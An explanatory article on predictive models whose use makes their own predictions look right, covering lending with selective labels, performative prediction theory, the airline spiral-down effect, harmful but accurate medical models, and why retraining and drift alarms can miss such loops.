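# Correcting predictive models that make themselves look right

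## What is a self-validating feedback loop?

A self-validating feedback loop occurs when people act on a model's predictions and their actions produce outcomes or records that agree with the model, whether or not it was right about what would have happened without those actions. Such loops can arise wherever organisations use statistical predictions to make decisions about people, for instance in lending, schooling, policing and medicine. Sociologists and economists described the pattern long before machine learning, mostly as the "self-fulfilling prophecy". Computer scientists have only recently begun to study it mathematically.

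Bank lending is an example of this loop. A bank keeps records of past loans, including facts about each borrower and whether they repaid. These records are its training data. The bank uses them to fit a model, a formula that estimates a new applicant's probability of default from facts about that applicant. It then deploys the model, which means it uses the estimates to make decisions, lending to applicants with a low estimated risk and refusing the rest. The bank is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys a model and acts on its predictions. After a year or two, the bank retrains the model by fitting it again on newer records. But these records include only people whom the earlier model rated as low risk. If the model wrongly rated young people with no credit history as high risk, the bank refused them loans and so has no repayment records that could reveal the mistake.

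A bank can find out how much it is missing only by lending to people it considers bad risks, and few banks do. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one lender that did, Monedo, which made very small loans in Spain. Besides accepting 39,579 applications in the ordinary way, Monedo approved 1,967 at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of the ordinary loans, 39 percent went bad, meaning the borrower missed at least three consecutive months of payments. Of the random loans, 66 percent went bad. A filter that works should produce a gap, but this one also means that the people who got ordinary loans were a much safer group than the applicants as a whole. When the researchers used only accepted loans to estimate how well a model would rank new applicants, their estimates were typically off by about 0.12 on the AUC scale, where 0.5 is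 chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In a simulation, an estimate based on past accepted loans put the default rate among the model's preferred applicants at about 1.4 percent, but the rate among those it preferred from a new pool of applicants was 21 percent.

Some of the refused applicants were good risks. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, and a rough calculation from that range and the two default rates suggests that about a fifth of those it refused would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues compared ten training methods, and the one that counted every refused applicant as a defaulter performed worst.

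### Hidden outcomes and changed outcomes

Refusing a loan hides whether the applicant would have repaid it, but doesn't change their ability to repay. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. A "label" is the recorded outcome of a case, and the operator's decisions select which cases get one. The problem also occurs outside banking. Judges, for example, learn whether a defendant would offend before trial only if they release that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes evaluation as the core difficulty, because the available data come from the decision system that someone hopes to improve.

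*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small, extreme example of this feedback loop, in which every applicant would repay a loan. The model uses one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. It multiplies x by a weight θ, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum B, and converts the product into a probability of repayment with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The bank accepts an applicant if θx is at least zero.

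If the bank could see everyone's outcomes, the best available weight would be 0, and at that weight it would accept everybody. But if it starts from any positive weight, it accepts only the applicants with x = +1, all of whom repay, and retraining on them raises θ to its maximum, B. If B is 3, the model now gives the accepted tenth a 95 percent chance of repaying, which fits the records well. It gives the other nine-tenths a 5 percent chance, when their true chance is 100 percent. The example is deliberately contrived, but it doesn't require any applicant to change their behaviour.

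Banks can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the mathematical study of the subject, describes a bank that estimates an elevated risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is about. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that certain borrowers default 10 percent of the time at the ordinary rate and 20 percent at the high one. The bank predicts 20 percent, charges the high rate, and finds that 200 out of 1,000 such borrowers default. Its prediction was exactly right, but 100 of those defaults happened because the bank acted on it.

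Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in their review of the field, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, that one lender can create both loops at once. The lender's refusals leave less data for the next model, and its interest rates change the behaviour of the people it accepts.

Which of these is happening matters a good deal for correcting the model. With selective labels, the missing outcomes could be learned. The bank can learn some of them by lending to a few people it would otherwise refuse, and sometimes another lender has already made such loans. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds a method on this possibility. When several decision-makers apply different rules, an applicant refused by one might have got a loan from another, which would provide the missing label.

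De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard statistical adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the operator has recorded everything relevant about each case. A common adjustment gives extra weight to the accepted borrowers who most resemble the refused ones. Kozodoi and colleagues note that the reweighted data still consist of accepted borrowers, so they include no examples of the kinds of borrowers the bank always refused.

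When the bank charges the high interest rate, it has an outcome for every borrower, and the outcomes match the prediction. Any mistake would be about how these borrowers would have done at the ordinary rate, and more loans on the same terms will only confirm the predicted 20 percent. To find such a mistake, the bank has to charge some similar borrowers less and compare the outcomes.

The distinction is less sharp than this suggests because, strictly speaking, a refused applicant's repayment is also hypothetical. If the bank lends to a few such people, it learns the repayment rate of applicants like them. Still, an analyst can count the missing outcomes in a file, whereas a complete file in which every prediction came true gives little reason to look further. This is partly why *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions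 should treat a deployed model as a change of policy and measure its effects on people, not only its accuracy.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Not all performative predictions come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two everyday examples in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, and it fills up. The self-defeating traffic forecast does not create a self-validating loop, because the operator's own records show that it failed.

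Schools that flag pupils at risk of dropping out hope to prove the forecast wrong. Wisconsin has run such a system since 2012, scoring pupils in grades 5 to 8 on how likely they are to finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores sorted pupils well. Nearly 97 percent of those rated low-risk graduated on time, against 70 percent of those rated high-risk. It is much less clear whether the flags helped anyone. Using the cut-off scores between risk categories, the paper estimated that a high-risk rating raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12, so the effect may well be zero. The good sorting doesn't show that the flags helped, because if the help had worked perfectly, high-risk pupils would have graduated at the same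 rate as everyone else and the scores would have looked poor.

A large randomised trial at eleven American public universities also had mixed results. According to Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, about half of some 10,000 low-income or first-generation students got a dedicated adviser, help with planning their degrees, and early alerts that came partly from an analytics system. After six years, 70 percent of both groups had graduated. At Georgia State, the only university that ran the programme for the full six years, the advised group's graduation rate was seven percentage points higher. Liu and colleagues cite the Georgia State gain, but it should be reported alongside the null result across all eleven universities. Because the same students got both the alerts and the advisers, nobody can tell from this trial how much the predictions contributed.

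Self-fulfilling predictions can also be benign. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives the example of a teacher who believes a pupil has great ability, sets harder material and communicates high expectations. The pupil then does well. If the teacher's belief was arbitrary, this is as much a loop as the bank's, but few parents would want to correct it. The bank's loop is harmful because the bank's decision ruled out a better outcome.

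### The idea before machine learning

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the pattern its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagines a sound bank in 1932 that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the rumour true. Merton thought such prophecies sustain a "reign of error", since the prophet can point to what happened as proof of having been right all along.

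Merton's main subject was racism. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Excluded from the unions and from many other jobs, thousands of Black workers had little choice but to take work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. Merton argued that the unionists had cause and effect backwards, because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers.

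Biggs later narrowed the definition. A different belief would have to have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must get the causal order wrong, thinking that their belief merely reflected how things already stood. British drivers keep to the left because they expect everyone else to, but they know this, so theirs is a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy. A bank that understands how much of its default rate comes from its own pricing isn't caught in a self-fulfilling prophecy either, though it may still be doing harm.

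In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and thereby invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a forecast can change behaviour and still come true. If ŷ is the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) is the outcome after people have read it, the forecast comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so the graph of R must meet the diagonal line where outcome and forecast are equal. In an invented election with a bandwagon effect, a candidate wins 30 percent of the vote plus four-tenths of whatever share the forecast gives. A forecast of 40 percent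 then produces 46 percent, a forecast of 60 produces 54, and a forecast of 50 produces 50.

This result is weaker than it may seem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a forecast exists but did not show how to compute it, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) records a later objection that real societies rarely respond as smoothly as the proof requires. More than one forecast can also come true. Merton's bank will survive if depositors believe it will and fail if they believe it will fail, so either forecast would come true if depositors believed it. A published forecast coming true therefore doesn't show that it was the only one that could have.

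This idea of a resting point carries over to the theory of performative prediction, where it is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the economists had in mind one central forecast about the whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person. That prediction can affect the person even if only the bank knows about it.

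The best-known case of a self-validating theory comes from financial markets. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied the Black-Scholes-Merton model (named in part for the economist Robert C. Merton), which prices options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarizes their 2003 work by saying that the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. MacKenzie later distinguished three things that people tend to confuse: a model may simply be in use, its use may change what people do, or its use may make the world more like the model. Only the last, which he called Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, is self-validation.

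### Correction from outside

Correction from outside means evidence, or a decision, that the model does not influence. Monedo's 1,967 loans to randomly chosen applicants are such evidence. Another bank's records may also count if it chose its borrowers by a different rule. If both banks buy the same credit score, their records will lack repayment outcomes for much the same kinds of applicants. More loans to applicants the model approved don't count, however many there are, and neither does a second model fitted to the same records.

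The definition includes decisions because evidence is sometimes not enough. Merton had little faith in educational campaigns against racial prejudice. He held that the circle breaks only when people abandon the assumption that started it, and the unions that admitted Black workers had to act before there was anything new to observe. Biggs questions another of Merton's examples, in which white Americans denied Black children decent schooling because they supposedly thought the children less able. He suspects that this belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case changing it would not have opened the schools. Similarly, if a bank would refuse a group of applicants whatever its model predicted, proof that they repay would improve the model but would not change the refusals.

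## Why does retraining on new data not correct the model?

When a model's predictions start to go wrong, operators usually retrain it on newer records. That helps if the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession. It helps much less with a self-validating loop, because the newer records come from decisions that the model guided. The retrained model can fit those records very well and still make the old mistake.

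### Stable and optimal models

Machine learning researchers normally treat data as coming from a fixed source and look for the model that fits the data best. In the founding paper on performative prediction, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues instead let the source depend on the model. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that the operator will see after deploying θ. The basic framework assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, whatever the operator deployed before it.

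Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from D, where "loss" is a measure of error such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The symbol θ appears twice because the choice of model affects both the forecasts and the outcomes. A performatively optimal model, θₒ, has the lowest performative risk of all the candidates:

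Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

A performatively stable model, θₛ, only has to fit its own data at least as well as any other model would:

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ

The difference is on the right-hand side. To count as optimal, a model must do at least as well as every rival does on the rival's own data. To count as stable, it need only do at least as well as its rivals on data that it produced itself. Retraining uses the easier comparison. It takes the data from the current model, θₜ, and finds the best fit to them:

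θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Once the operator has a stable model, retraining returns the same model, even if another would have produced better results.

### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose a lender deals with a group of similar borrowers. If it predicts that 10 percent or fewer will default, it charges them a low interest rate, and 5 percent default. If it predicts more than 10 percent, it charges a high rate, and 20 percent default. (The numbers are invented.)

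A lender that forecasts 15 percent default charges the high interest rate, and 20 percent of its borrowers default. It retrains, forecasts 20 percent, charges the high interest rate again and sees 20 percent default again, so further retraining changes nothing. If the same lender had started with a forecast of 9 percent, it would have charged the low interest rate, seen 5 percent default, and settled on a forecast of 5 percent. Both the 5 and 20 percent forecasts are stable, and each exactly matches the default rate the lender observes.

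Only the 5 percent forecast is optimal. If a forecast p matches the default rate, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5 percent and 0.16 at 20 percent. The 5 percent forecast has a lower error because rarer defaults are easier to predict, and here it is also better for the borrowers.

After one deployment, the lender at 20 percent can confirm that its model is stable by fitting the best model to the resulting records and getting 20 percent back. The lender can't learn from those records that 5 percent would be better, and they even seem to show that it would be worse. A 5 percent forecast tested on the high-rate borrowers has a squared error of 0.1825, compared with 0.16 for the current model, so a routine test on past data would reject the better model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges what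 they already believe.

Finding the optimum requires evidence about models that the operator hasn't deployed. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an analyst can check stability by looking at a single model, but must compare every candidate on the data it would produce to certify an optimum. One trial of the low rate would be enough for this lender, because its borrowers respond in only two ways. People can respond to a model with many parameters in far more ways, and the operator usually doesn't know those responses in advance.

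When some outcomes are hidden, even the model with the lowest loss can be a bad one. In the earlier bank example, all applicants would repay. Suppose one model accepts only a tenth of them and predicts a 95 percent chance that each will repay, while another accepts everyone and predicts 50 percent. If the bank scores each model only on the loans it makes, the restrictive model has a much lower loss (0.05 against 0.69 on the usual logarithmic measure), although it wrongly refuses nine applicants in ten.

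### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond mildly enough to the model. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change. If two models differ by some distance, their data distributions differ by at most ε times that distance.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A positive γ means that each set of data has one clear best fit.
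- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to the stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

With squared error and a single forecast probability, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. For a lender, this means that raising the forecast by one percentage point must change the default rate by less than one point. Suppose the lender's interest rate rises gradually with predicted risk, so that the default rate is 3 percent plus 0.4 times the forecast. If the forecast starts at 15 percent, retraining moves it to 9, then 6.6, then about 5.6, and it approaches 5. The earlier lender's forecast also started at 15 percent but got stuck at 20, because its borrowers' default rate jumped by 15 points as the forecast crossed 10 percent, and no value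 of ε can bound a jump.

The theorem fails if any one of its conditions is missing. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. The researchers also ran a simulation with credit records from 18,357 people, in which applicants could adjust three of ten features to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted their features a little and diverged when they adjusted them a lot. A version of retraining that took small steps towards the best fit settled even in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover. But the simulated applicants' adjustments didn't affect whether they would default, so the experiment provides no evidence about self-fulfilling interest rates.

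Jumps are common in practice because operators often act on cut-offs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin's dropout warnings, though the estimated effect at that cut-off was so small that it may have been zero. They prove that an operator can always reach a form of stability by choosing at random among the models that a "no regret" training method has produced over time. "No regret" means that the method's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on all past records, instead of only the latest, meets this condition in many settings. In the example that alternated between 1 and 0, retraining this way would make the forecasts hover around one half, and about half of the outcomes would be 1s.

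Farina and Perdomo present this as good news, since it helps explain why ordinary training methods don't usually send models into runaway loops. But they guarantee only that the models look optimal in hindsight on data the models shaped. The lender stuck at 20 percent already has such a model, so the guarantee doesn't show that a model is right.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

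If feedback is mild, there may be little to correct. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that any stable model is within a distance of 2Lε/γ of any optimal one, where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. The maximum distance therefore shrinks as ε does.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified version, that chance is 50 percent plus a fifth of the forecast. The stable forecast is 62.5 percent, and the coin then lands heads exactly that often. The optimal forecast is about 66.7 percent, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3 percent of the time. Its average error is lower because slightly overstating the chance of heads makes the coin a little more predictable. The formula allows the two forecasts to differ by up to 20 percentage points, but they differ by only about 4, and their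 average squared errors are nearly identical, at 0.234 for the stable forecast and 0.233 for the optimal one. An operator facing feedback this weak could reasonably rely on retraining alone.

Stronger feedback can make the stable model the worst one available, even when retraining still converges. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this can happen for ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, and that the excess loss has no general upper limit. For a squared-error forecast, that range is one half to 1. Suppose borrowers default at a rate of 20 percent plus six-tenths of the forecast. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50 percent, which matches the resulting default rate but has an average squared error of 0.25. A forecast of zero would lower the default rate to 20 percent and the error to 0.20. If the lender started at zero, each retraining would make its forecasts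 less accurate.

However, in this example a forecast of 100 percent is as accurate as a forecast of zero. It raises the default rate to 80 percent, so its error is also 0.20. If the base rate is 21 percent instead of 20, the performatively optimal model is the one that forecasts certain default and so causes the most defaults. Its error is 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of zero.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two routes to accuracy by splitting performative risk into two parts. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement, then

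PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The part before the brackets is the new model's loss on today's data, and ordinary learning reduces it. The part in brackets is the change in loss from moving the data, called steering. If the lender with the 21 percent base rate currently forecasts zero percent, a forecast of 100 percent would have a loss of 0.79 on today's borrowers. Deploying it would cut that loss by 0.60, entirely by causing more defaults.

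Lenders want repayment more than accuracy, so a lender that forecast default for every borrower would presumably notice the losses. An online platform that earns more when its users are predictable has less reason to object if its model steers them. For the same reason, paying forecasters for accuracy alone can be risky when their forecasts affect the outcome. Finding the optimal model fixes poor predictions, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are good.

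### How an airline can learn to sell everything cheaply

Airline pricing provides an early example of retraining that made decisions steadily worse. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies airlines that estimate demand for expensive tickets from past sales. It shows mathematically how a wrong assumption about customers can make full-fare sales and revenue fall from one flight to the next.

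*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) gives a small numerical example. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 customers want to fly. All of them would pay the full fare of 400, but they buy a ticket for 100 if one is available. The airline wrongly assumes that full-fare and cheap-fare customers are separate groups. Before each flight, it uses a standard formula called Littlewood's rule to decide how many seats to hold back for the full fare. The rule holds a seat back if the chance of selling it at 400 is at least 100/400, or one in four. In practice, the airline sets the number of seats held back to the 75th percentile of full-fare demand on past flights.

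On the first flight, the airline happens to hold back all 60 seats. Everyone pays 400, and it records a full-fare demand of 50. So it holds back 50 seats on the second flight and offers the other 10 at the cheap fare. Ten customers take them, so the airline records a full-fare demand of 40. Once these lower figures make up three-quarters of its history, it holds back fewer seats, and even more customers buy cheap tickets.

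| Flights | Seats held for full fare | Sold at 400 | Sold at 100 | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

By the end, the airline forecasts no full-fare demand and sees none, although every passenger would have paid 400. Eijken assumes that the airline observes every customer who arrives, including any it turns away, so missing records didn't cause this. But the airline never sees what those customers would have done without the cheap tickets.

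The direction of the spiral depends on the number of customers. With more than 60, the same procedure raises the number of protected seats until nobody can buy a cheap ticket. With exactly 60, it confirms whatever number of protected seats, between 0 and 60, the airline started with.

An earlier paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), compares updating the model with leaving it alone. In their simulated example, customers arrive at random for a flight with 100 seats, and the best policy is to hold back 95. An airline that used its wrong model once, without updating it, would hold back 70 and lose some revenue. When the airline kept updating the model from sales, the number of seats held back fell to the worst possible value in all ten simulated runs. The paper mentions that some practitioners already knew of the effect, but it doesn't measure it at a real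 airline.

Eijken also simulated a modified pricing rule that allows for customers who trade down to cheaper tickets. It reduced the spiral without eliminating it.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Game theorists call the general form of this trap a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when everyone plays this way. Their beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently can be wrong, and they don't find out because they never act differently. The lender stuck at 20 percent fits the description if it believes that its borrowers would be just as risky at the low rate.

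Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, point out that some mistakes are much easier to discover than others. A government that tries a bad policy because of a false belief will eventually see the error in the results, but if the belief keeps it from trying a good policy, it gets no results that could reveal the error. Similarly, a bank's records show which loans lost money, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

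Their main example shows that even data with some variation can mislead. An international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to foreign investors. An investor has two units to invest. Each unit creates a total benefit of 3 in a country that grants a monopoly and 4 in a country that requires competition, but the investor earns more from a monopoly. Usually both countries grant monopolies, and each gets one unit. In a tenth of cases, one country refuses, and the investor puts both units into the other.

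The agency's economists find from these records that countries without monopolies get a benefit of zero, while countries with them average 3.3, so they recommend monopolies. But if both countries refused monopolies at once, the investor would have nowhere better to go and would invest in both, giving each a benefit of 4. The economists need to evaluate this joint refusal, but their records only show countries refusing one at a time.

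Experimenting can correct a false belief, and patient decision-makers have more reason to experiment because they have longer to benefit from what they learn. But even a careful learner can be left with a false belief. Fudenberg and Levine note that a perfectly rational learner who believes the world is unchanging will normally stop experimenting once the expected value of further information is low enough.

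### What retraining can recover

Retraining does sometimes remove a model's mistakes, even when feedback is strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, July 2026) proves that retraining can recover patterns that don't depend on the model. The paper includes no experiments.

In its main example, a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Average watch time is α times the video's quality plus β times the site's prediction. Quality is what Hardt calls a stable signal, a part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence. Retraining then follows a simple rule:

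new prediction = α × quality + β × old prediction

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, so the site's influence far outweighs quality. Video A has a quality of 10 and video B a quality of 20, but the site starts with the predictions reversed, at 20 for A and 10 for B. After one retraining they are 19 and 11, and after two they are 18.1 and 11.9. The seventh retraining puts B ahead, and the predictions then approach 10 and 20. They converge because each retraining keeps only nine-tenths of the previous error, while quality contributes every time.

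If β is 1 or more, this rule no longer settles by itself. Hardt shows that regularisation, a common technique that penalises large predictions, can restore convergence. A penalty of strength δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, and for positive feedback the predictions converge if β is less than 1 + δ. They end up proportional to quality, so they rank the videos correctly, but they can be far from the actual watch times. With β at 2 and δ at 4, they settle at a fifth of those times. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also recovers the ranking, unless the starting predictions point in exactly the opposite direction to quality.

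The rule also lets us measure the feedback. Video A's prediction fell by 1 in the first round and by 0.9 in the second, and the ratio of those changes gives β = 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 times the old prediction from the new one leaves 1 for A and 2 for B, so two retrainings are enough to find their relative quality. The calculation works only if viewers' behaviour and the strength of the feedback stay constant over both rounds.

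These results apply to fewer loops than the paper's title might suggest, because they require the model's influence to follow a particular mathematical form, which the lender's jump at 10 percent does not. The ranking can also fail if the site influences some videos more than others, as Hardt acknowledges. Suppose A has a quality of 10 and a β of 0.9, while B has a quality of 12 and a β of 0.8. With α still at 0.1 and no penalty, their predictions settle at 10 and 6, so the worse video permanently ranks higher. The stable signal also needn't be quality. If viewers reliably click on misleading thumbnails, retraining will recover that preference just as well.

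Hardt extends the argument to language models retrained partly on generated text, where real text is the stable signal. Every version of the argument requires each kind of case to keep appearing in the data, even if it becomes rare. If a bank always refuses a group of applicants, it never observes whether they would have repaid, so retraining can't recover any stable signal those repayments would have contained.

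## How can anyone tell that a model is making itself look right?

Operators usually check a deployed model by comparing its predictions with what happened. The lender stuck at 20 percent would pass that check every month, even though its own high interest rate causes most of the defaults.

Accuracy checks can also be misleading, because a model's accuracy sometimes improves when the people it affects do worse. The most precise results on this come from medicine.

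### When accuracy rises because patients do worse

Doctors often use predicted survival to decide who should get a treatment that is scarce or has bad side effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. After experts advise it to treat fewer of them, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. It then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

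Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have slow tumours and 500 have fast ones. With treatment, 80 percent of the slow group and 50 percent of the fast group survive six months. Without treatment, only 30 percent of the fast group do. The total number of survivors is 650 when the hospital treats everyone and falls to 550 after it withdraws treatment from the fast group.

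The model's AUC goes up. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. For a model that only distinguishes slow tumours from fast ones, this works out as

AUC = ½ × (1 + share of survivors with slow tumours − share of deaths with slow tumours)

Before the change, 400 of the 650 survivors and 100 of the 350 patients who died had slow tumours, which gives an AUC of about 0.66. After the change, 400 of the 550 survivors and 100 of the 450 patients who died had slow tumours, which gives an AUC of about 0.75. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that its model had improved, even though 100 more patients had died.

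Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the model's policy than it was before. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This is narrower than a self-validating loop, since AUC only measures how well the model ranks patients. In their main theorem, they prove that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling, and they describe which ones.

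The theorem assumes a very simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as slow or fast growth. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups at least a little, and doctors give it to the group with the better predicted survival, AUC cannot fall. Using the model does harm if doctors used to treat everyone, because one group loses a useful treatment, but AUC rises just as it does when they used to treat no one and one group gains that treatment.

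These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past patients, so a hospital can't protect itself by insisting on a well-validated model. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even at ordinary treatment effects, and in some of them AUC rose by more than 0.1.

A model that helps patients can also look worse once it is in use. Suppose that a clinic has never offered a preventive drug, and that half of its patients have a 40 percent risk of a heart attack and the other half a 10 percent risk. The clinic then uses a model to identify the high-risk half and gives them the drug, which lowers their risk to 20 percent. The share of all patients who have a heart attack falls from 25 to 15 percent, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to about 0.60. Someone who monitored only AUC might withdraw the model for poor performance.

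Because only one group's treatment changes in this setting, the direction of the change in AUC reveals whether that group did better or worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out all the combinations:

| What the model predicts | Whom doctors treated before | AUC rose | AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival; doctors now treat patients likely to have it | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
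| A good outcome; doctors now treat patients likely to have it | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; doctors now treat patients likely to have it | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; doctors now treat patients likely to have it | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the heart-attack model in the last. The table is easy to misuse, though. If the hospital had kept treating everyone but the share of fast tumours had fallen from half to a fifth, AUC would have dropped from 0.66 to 0.62 without any patient's chances changing. Anyone using the table would have taken that drop as a sign of benefit. Real models also use many features, and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at a model that a hospital deployed without a proper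 trial.

### What calibration can reveal

Checking calibration works better in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 50 percent of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 30 percent did after deployment. A hospital that compared predicted with observed survival in each group would notice the gap.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore changed nothing that matters to patients. Hospitals that require calibration to hold after deployment are in effect requiring the model to be useless for choosing treatments.

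A failed check is harder to interpret. The heart-attack model also loses its calibration, since it predicted a 40 percent risk and the clinic observed 20 percent, but that gap is the benefit of the drug. Sicker patients or a change in another treatment could also produce a gap.

Refitting the model, the usual response to poor calibration, hides the harm in the radiotherapy example. The refitted model predicts 80 percent survival for slow tumours and 30 percent for fast ones, which matches the new records exactly. It also makes treating fast tumours look even less worthwhile. The theorem no longer helps, because the "past patients" are now people whom the hospital treated according to the first model. To keep the evidence, the hospital would have to save the original predictions and record when it changed its treatment policy.

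An alternative is to compare patient outcomes before and after deployment. This would catch the fall from 65 to 55 percent survival, but other things may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which doctors or other caregivers get access to the model. If the patients of caregivers with access do worse on average, the model is doing harm, whatever its AUC.

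### Alarms that watch for change

Many companies run software that raises an alarm when it detects "drift", a change in the incoming data or in a model's errors. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested whether two standard drift alarms could detect a self-fulfilling loop. In the paper's simulations, predictions affect which cases arrive next, as when a lender approves one kind of applicant and more people of that kind apply.

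An alarm called DDM, which responds to rising error rates, never detected the loop, because the loop tended to reduce the model's errors. Another alarm, ADWIN, responds to changes in the data. When the researchers paired it with a model that caused loops, it detected all but the weakest ones. However, it can't distinguish a loop from a change with another cause, such as a recession.

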